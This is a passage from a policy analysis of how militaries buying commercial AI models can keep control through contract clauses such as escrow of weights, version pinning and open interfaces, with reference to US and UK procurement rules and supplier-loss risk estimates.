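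No such holding of a frontier model is publicly known. Governments at the G7 summit in June discussed a more modest "trusted partners" scheme for access to advanced models, according to Chatham House. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to guarantee one another access, since a commercial contract cannot bind the state that issues an export order. A guarantee would make an order more damaging diplomatically, but a government that thinks its security is at stake may still issue one.

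The remaining choice is to accept dependence and prepare for interruptions. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend recording the loss of frontier AI as a risk in national registers and procurement terms. They also argue that a country with limited money currently gets more protection per pound from basic cyber security than from training an advanced model, because the documented AI attacks exploited old weaknesses such as default passwords. Accepting dependence could be sensible for the army tool as long as analysts can still sort by hand, but it would be reckless for an air-defence system with no other way to identify targets.

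### Whether interdependence restrains the stronger partner

Some officials and analysts think that a country can protect itself without owning a complete AI industry, if its partner also needs something from it. This is British policy. In April 2026 the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, called for greater "control and leverage" over AI (DSIT, 2026). A minister later told the Lords that Britain wants to own technologies "that no one else can live without", particularly in AI hardware. The Netherlands already has such a technology through ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips.

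The stronger partner also loses customers when it uses its power. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation, where the possibility that the United States would deny access to GPS helped persuade Europe to pay for Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou. RUSI expects restrictions on closed American models to push developing countries towards Chinese models. Rozenshtein thinks one reason the US government wanted to settle the Anthropic dispute quickly was that a long ban could damage confidence in the American AI industry.

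These pressures did not prevent the order of 12 June, and Britain's request for an exemption reportedly failed. They may have helped to shorten the suspension, but in his letter Lutnick gave Anthropic's security promises as the reason for ending it. The United States resumed support for Ukraine after Kyiv accepted a proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, which suggests that Ukraine's dependence gave Washington the leverage it wanted.

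Timing also favours the country that hosts the model. If the Netherlands stopped servicing chip-making machines, the effects would reach American companies over weeks or months, whereas Anthropic's foreign users lost Fable 5 in an evening. An ally's leverage might therefore help to end a long cut-off, but its army would have to manage the first weeks with the models, data and trained analysts it already had.

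## Contract terms that keep control with the buyer

When an army is cut off from its supplier, what it still has in the first weeks depends largely on a contract it signed years earlier. The programme office can no longer bargain by then. The supplier may be hostile, bankrupt, or friendly but forbidden by its government to help, and few clauses work in all three cases.

Courts are usually too slow to restore a service that analysts need today. Anthropic sued the Pentagon on 9 March 2026 and won a temporary suspension of the government's actions 17 days later, which is quick for litigation. A court is also unlikely to order a company to break its own country's export law. Withholding payment works faster, but only against a company that still expects to be paid and is free to act.

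A contract clause is most dependable when the supplier has already carried it out. An army that has the model weights on its own servers can keep running the model during a legal dispute with the supplier. If the contract only requires the supplier to deliver the weights once a dispute begins, the army has to rely on that same supplier to comply.

### Finding out what the supplier does

An inspection and test clause requires the supplier to show the programme office its training records and test results, and to give the office time to try each version on the army's own images. The office can enforce this before acceptance by refusing to pay or to install the version. After acceptance, its best protection is a test set that it owns. Building the set is the main cost, but the office can then test any model it hosts without asking anyone.

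These rights can fail if the army buys its tool from an integrator, because it may have no contract with the company that trained the model. Inspecting the integrator's offices reveals little about the model's weights. Tall, Mehrens and Evans, lawyers at Faegre Drinker, recommend passing audit rights down the whole supply chain, along with access to logs and documentation of how the system reaches its decisions. The other clauses also need to be passed down the supply chain.

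A notice clause requires the supplier to warn the office before changing the weights, filters or terms of use, or retiring a version. Giving notice takes the supplier little effort, but the office needs staff to read the notice and time to test the change. If the supplier makes a change without notice, the office may be entitled to a refund or a rollback, but neither will undo any bad rankings the changed system has already produced.

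Suppliers often publish their usage policies on web pages that they can edit at any time, but American law now gives the Pentagon some protection against silent edits. Section 802 of the 2026 defence authorisation act requires every document cited in a Pentagon contract to be marked with the version that applies, according to *A Comprehensive Review*, Briefing Papers' legal guide to the act. If the marking is missing, the version in force when the Pentagon invited bids applies. A supplier whose policy forms part of such a contract should therefore be unable to tighten it by editing the page, though it can still train its next model to refuse more requests.

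An incident-reporting clause requires the supplier to tell the buyer about problems found by other customers. If a hospital or another army discovers that the model misreads images taken through haze, the supplier may know months before the programme office does. The clause should require the supplier to describe which inputs cause errors and what users should do until the fault is fixed, since a vague warning about "very long run times" did not help the Patriot crew at Dhahran. The clause is hard to enforce because the office cannot easily tell when a report is missing, but it can inspect the supplier's incident log once a year and charge a penalty for anything the supplier concealed. Each report exposes the supplier to legal risk, and the office has to keep someone on call to act on the reports it receives.

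### Holding the parts

The army tool depends on the images, the analysts' judgements, the standing instructions, the logs, the supplier's base model and any weights that fine-tuning has added or changed, and these may belong to different parties. An ownership clause assigns most of them to the army, requires the supplier to hand over a copy at each update, and bars it from training other products on the army's data. The army can then enforce its rights by using its own copies. It will probably pay a higher fee, because the supplier gives up data it could have used.

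Owning fine-tuned weights is less useful than it sounds. An adapter, the small set of extra weights that customers often add, works only with the base model the contractor trained it for. If fine-tuning changes the whole model, the resulting file contains nearly everything the supplier wants to protect, so the supplier is more likely to license it than to transfer ownership. That licence must continue after the contract ends. The judgements are the most portable asset, because an engineer can use them to train and test a rival's model.

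Version pinning requires the supplier to keep a tested version available and supported until the buyer approves another. If the army or its cloud host controls installation, software can enforce this by blocking any file not on the register of approved versions. If the supplier runs the servers, the army must rely on the supplier's promise. The army can run the same 100 images through the system every morning and compare the scores, which may reveal a change but cannot prevent one. The supplier will charge for the hardware and staff needed to maintain old versions.

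When the supplier hosts a model, the office can ask it to place the weights in escrow, as software buyers have long done for source code. The supplier gives a third party a copy of the weights, the software that runs them and instructions, and the third party releases everything to the army if an event listed in the contract occurs. That event should be something the third party can check for itself, such as 72 hours without service. If the trigger is a "material breach", the supplier can dispute it and the third party will wait for a court to rule.

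The holder also has to be somewhere the army can reach. A holder in the United States would have to obey an American export order, just as the supplier would, and placing the weights abroad might need a licence. The army must own enough servers to run what it receives, and should load the deposit at least once a year, because an untested copy may be missing a file. The supplier will worry most about theft, since each additional copy is another target.

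### Leaving

A transition clause obliges the supplier to continue the service for a fixed period after either side gives notice, and to hand over its instructions and its list of known faults. Tall and colleagues also recommend a business continuity clause and a disaster recovery plan. The supplier may still send only its least experienced engineer if it leaves after a dispute, or nobody if it goes bankrupt. The office can reduce this dependence by collecting the documents every year and withholding part of the final payment. It should also allow plenty of time for the transition, since six months was too short to remove Claude.

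An open interface is a published description of how two components exchange data. The integrator would document how the army tool sends images to the model and reads the scores, so that another company could connect a different model. Before paying, the office can check the description by giving it to a second contractor and asking for a working connection. An open interface takes extra design work at the start, but adding one later costs more.

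A rehearsed-exit clause requires the supplier and integrator to take part in a planned day on which the reserve model replaces the main one. The analysts lose some time, but the office learns whether the deposit loads and the interface works. Making a payment due only after the exercise gives both companies a reason to take part.

The terms below are illustrative, and an office would have to adjust the periods to its own risks.

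| Clause | Loss it addresses | Term for the army tool | In a crisis | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection and test rights | Steering and prediction | Each version goes through 3,000 rankings that the supplier has never seen | The office can refuse to install or pay | About 10,000 hours of analysts' time for the first test set |
| Ownership of data and fine-tuned weights | Steering, withdrawal | The army owns its images, judgements and logs, and has a lasting licence for the fine-tuned model | Works at once from the army's copies | A higher fee, storage |
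| Version pinning | Prediction, supplier's changes | No new version without written approval; two years' support for the old one | Works at once if the army controls installation | Later improvements and fixes |
| Notice of changes | Supplier's changes | 60 days' warning of new versions, filters, terms and retirements | Supports a claim afterwards | Staff to read and test |
| Incident reporting | Programming errors, hijacking | A report within 72 hours, with the affected inputs and a workaround | Depends on the supplier's honesty | Legal risk for the supplier, on-call staff for the army |
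| Deposit of weights | Withdrawal, another state's order | A working copy in the army's own country, released after 72 hours without service | Works within days if the army has tried it | Holder's fee, servers, risk of theft |
| Transition help | Withdrawal | Up to 12 months' service at a price fixed in advance | Fails if the supplier is bankrupt or under an export ban | The price of the option |
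| Open interfaces | Withdrawal | Full documentation of the link between platform and model | Works if another model is already connected | Design time, more for attackers to study |
| Rehearsed exit | Withdrawal, slow repair | One day a year without the main model | Staff know what to do | A day of slower work |

Pinning alone would have prevented the overnight change that removed 30 objects from the analyst's list. The new version would have needed approval first, and a test on army images would probably have exposed such a large omission. But the supplier would eventually retire the old version. If every later version refused the same task, pinning would have given the army up to two years to find another model.

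### American rules for buying AI

The most detailed American rules on these clauses are in White House memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Office of Management and Budget, 2025). It applies to contracts that agencies put out to bid or renew from 30 September 2025 onwards.

The memorandum's strictest parts concern testing and data. Agencies must run their independent tests on data they have defined themselves, and vendors must provide the access and time needed for testing. The memorandum also recommends that the vendor have no access to the test data and that the data resemble real use as closely as possible. Contracts must permanently bar vendors from training their commercial products on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent. They must also reduce the risk of lock-in, where changing vendors becomes too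 expensive. Suggested measures include portable data and models, knowledge transfer, and rights to code and models that the vendor produces under the contract.

The memorandum's other terms are weaker. It only encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before release, or that the vendor return to the old version if the new one fails. Agencies should "consider" asking for notice of new features, and should have a process for keeping the components they need available for as long as necessary. The memorandum does not require incident reporting or a deposit of model weights.

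M-25-22 does not apply to AI that an agency buys as part of a national security system. By law, that term covers systems used for intelligence, for the command of forces, in weapons or for other critical military missions, but not for routine administration such as payroll. An American version of the army tool would almost certainly fall outside the memorandum, while a Pentagon tool for sorting job applications might fall within it. The intelligence agencies are exempt altogether. The rules therefore leave out the systems where losing a model would do the most damage, although a defence office can still copy the clauses into its own contracts.

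### The modular open systems law

A separate American law does cover weapons. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* requires major defence programmes that have entered technology or system development since 1 January 2019 to use a modular open system approach "to the maximum extent practicable". This is meant to let engineers add, remove or replace major components throughout a platform's life. The same requirement applies to other defence acquisition programmes.

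A programme must either follow widely supported standards at the relevant interfaces or obtain a machine-readable description of each interface, covering which values may pass between components and what each field means. Under a provision reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, Armed Forces*, officials may not approve a major programme for full development until they have determined in writing that its main interfaces are clearly defined. The next provision in that text requires the services to obtain enough documentation to integrate a third party's component. In the sample tender wording in *Modular Open Systems Approach (MOSA) (10 U.S. Code § 4401)*, bidders describe which components they expect to change and how they will handle the licence rights.

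For a commercial AI model, this law provides access to the interface but not to the model itself. A contractor who knows how the army tool sends an image and reads a score can attach a rival model, but gains no right to run the old one. The detailed delivery rules were also written for weapon systems. Congress allowed the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to extend them to other software, but did not require it.

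Sources differ on whether the requirement has recently become stricter. War on the Rocks reports that the 2026 authorisation act strengthened the definition to require non-proprietary, machine-readable interfaces. Counsel Stack's *Requirement for modular open system approach in major defense acquisition programs; definitions* reproduces the main provision and records only a changed cross-reference from that act. The House Armed Services Committee's *HR 8800 National Defense Authorization Act For Fiscal Year 2027 Chairman Mark*, a draft bill, has another section on modular systems and technical data. A contract should therefore spell out its interface terms rather than rely on a reference to the statute.

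Compliance has been uneven. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition*, published in January 2025, examined 20 programmes and found that 14 reported using a modular approach to at least some extent, about 30 years after the Pentagon first encouraged open specifications for electronics. None of the 20 had formally analysed the costs and benefits, and most had not covered all the main planning elements. GAO expects benefits from competition and cheaper upgrades, but without those analyses it is hard to say how often the benefits exceed the cost.

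The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy pairs the "any lawful use" clause with calls for open-architecture systems and an end to "blockers" on data sharing, Defense One (2026) reports. The clause limits what a supplier can forbid. Open architecture makes the supplier easier to replace, so the buyer has less need to win every argument about permitted uses.

### British practice and the AI Model Arena

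Britain has no equivalent single list of clauses for defence AI. JSP 936 governs the responsible use of AI, and Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* also directs buyers to the government's general guidance on buying AI. The law firm warns that procurement rules often limit how much the parties can change a contract after it is awarded. If the army might later let its tool request drone flights, the original contract should cover that use and the tests it would need.

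In March 2026, the Ministry of Defence's Defence AI Centre opened its AI Model Arena, a secure platform where suppliers run their models against military tasks. It should be able to assess up to 100 models at once and give suppliers feedback, according to Government Technology's *Defence AI Centre launches AI Model Arena*.

On 3 September, the Ministry of Defence announced a competition, *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, for models that could detect military objects for drones operating in a swarm. The first stage was due to run from 16 September to 11 October. In the second, from 14 to 30 October, selected suppliers were due to work with military users on more representative data. A third stage is planned for early 2027. The ministry judges suppliers on how their models perform, not just on written proposals.

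This gives the buyer evidence while it can still withdraw, and makes a second supplier cheaper to find, since the runner-up has already completed the same task. But suppliers receive feedback and, later, data, so they may learn to do well on the Arena's images in particular. The ministry therefore needs a final set of images that no supplier has seen. Hogan Lovells also points out that a test before deployment cannot settle the disputes that arise when several organisations begin to rely on a tool and move it closer to operations.

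Buyers may have little time to negotiate. Since April 2026 the ministry has put software and AI through a three-month fast track, compared with a previous average of 6.5 years, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). An office that drafts every clause from scratch could use up the three months on the contract alone. Standard clauses would help, and M-25-22 provides for a shared store of them for American agencies.

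### What a second supplier is worth

Suppose each of two suppliers has a 5% chance of being lost to the army in a given year. The figure is illustrative. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing both is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%.

Now suppose that three points of each supplier's 5% come from a cause they share, such as one government or one cloud host. In years when the shared cause does not strike, each supplier must then have a chance of about 2.1% of failing for its own reasons, to bring its total to 5%. The chance of losing both is

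0.03 + 0.97 × 0.021² ≈ 0.0304, or about 3%.

| Arrangement | Chance of losing every supplier in a year | Chance of this happening at least once in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 5% | 40% |
| Two suppliers with no shared cause | 0.25% | 2.5% |
| Two suppliers with a shared cause | About 3% | 27% |

The difference is even larger in practice. The 0.25% includes years in which one supplier fails in January and the other in November, by which time the army may have replaced the first. If a replacement takes two months and the failures happen at random times, the army is without both suppliers at once in only about three in ten of the years when both fail, whereas a shared cause removes both on the same day.

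Adding a third supplier with the same weakness would lower the risk only from 3.04% to 3.00%. Removing a shared cause of failure lowers it more. If a common cloud host accounts for two of the three percentage points of shared risk, and the army moves its second model to an unrelated host that is equally reliable, the chance of losing both models falls to about 1.2%.

The army can also use these figures to estimate what it should pay for a second supplier. If a year without any model would cause $50m of damage, a fully independent second supplier is worth up to about $2.4m a year, while one that shares the cause behind three percentage points of the failure risk is worth just under $1m. The office would have to subtract the cost of testing and maintaining the second model.

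The three companies' models on GenAI.mil give users "a first, second and third opinion", according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*. This helps users check an answer, but they would lose access to all three models if the platform failed.

### Where the clauses conflict

Pinning delays security fixes. The contract can avoid some of these delays by pinning the weights separately from the servers and software libraries that run them. The host can then fix ordinary software flaws without changing the model, though it must still check that the rankings stay the same. A weakness in the model itself, such as a newly discovered way to plant instructions in a patrol report, may need retraining and therefore a new version.

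The office needs a faster process for such cases. If it owns the judged test set, it can rerun all 3,000 rankings without taking more of the analysts' time. On spare servers that handle 111 objects a second, the army's normal load, this would take about three hours. The contract should name the person who then compares the risk of an attack on the old version with the risk of new errors in its replacement. It should also allow the office to restrict the tool to trusted reports while it decides.

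More suppliers also mean more tests, because each model has to be tested on every mission, and a good result on one mission is weak evidence about another. An office with five missions and four new versions a year has 20 tests to run for one model and 40 for two. If it limits each model to one version a year, the total for both falls to ten, but each version stays in use longer while enemy equipment and methods of attack change. An office short of testers may therefore be better protected by one well-tested model and regular practice in manual sorting than by adding a reserve model nobody has tested.

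Denying the supplier access to the system protects secrets and prevents sudden changes, but it also excludes the people best able to diagnose a fault. The Army corrected the Patriot's clock only after its engineers received recordings from Israeli batteries in the field. The contract for the army tool could require the supplier to keep a few security-cleared engineers who can examine a copy of the system on army premises but have no access to the live tool. The office could also reproduce a fault with unclassified images and send those to the supplier, though some faults will appear only with classified images.

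Officials told GAO that publicly available interfaces may also help adversaries find and exploit weaknesses. American law lets the office limit the full interface description to approved contractors, but doing so narrows the competition that the open interface was meant to create.

Wei and Shu argue that even good rollback and documentation clauses leave the army dependent on the supplier if the tool's central rules exist only inside the supplier's model. They want procurement offices to score bids on how easily the army could replace each model. That would favour an integrator who keeps the alert thresholds and approval rules in software the army owns.

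### Suppliers' objections and the record so far

Suppliers object most strongly to losing control of intellectual property. Both chambers' drafts of the 2026 authorisation act contained "right to repair" provisions, which would have changed who may use the data needed to maintain equipment. Congress dropped them after manufacturers and others raised concerns about their property rights, according to Briefing Papers. An AI company has a stronger reason to object, because its model weights are the finished product, whereas a maintenance manual only helps somebody repair a radar.

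Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* warns contractors that the Pentagon may ask to buy government-purpose rights even in commercial products. These rights generally let the government pass technical data to another company for government work. Section 805 of the act also orders the Pentagon to find gaps in the data it needs to maintain major systems and to ask contractors for options, including a priced option, under which the government agrees a price now and pays only if it later needs the data. A priced option would suit a deposit of weights, since the supplier would know what it would be paid if the holder released them.

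Suppliers also want a way to stop misuse. In a fictional case by Hogan Lovells, a company supplies a British defence organisation with a tool for sorting sensor data and keeps a contractual right to suspend it. A contractor feeds the output into another system, and the material later supports a decision about where to send a drone. The company thinks this breaches its ban on targeting, but the customer disagrees because it thinks a human made the decision. Suspending the tool during this dispute would defeat the customer's continuity clause. The parties could instead agree that the supplier may object and may refuse to support new uses, but must keep existing uses running while a named panel decides.

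The best evidence that buyers' controls can work comes from the Pentagon's hosting arrangements for Claude, which left Anthropic unable to change the model during an operation. There is no evidence of how well these arrangements would have worked against a supplier that was trying to get around them. When an American portal closed, Ukraine reportedly kept its access to satellite images bought through its own accounts. This supports having buyers hold rights directly, though images are easier to keep than a working AI service.

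A good clause is also wasted if the buyer neglects it. In their explanation of the 2026 act, legislators blamed the department's problems with technical data on its early planning and resourcing decisions and, in some cases, on its failure to adequately inspect and manage data it had negotiated for. A programme office could make the same mistake with deposited model weights if it pays the holder every year but never has anyone load the files.
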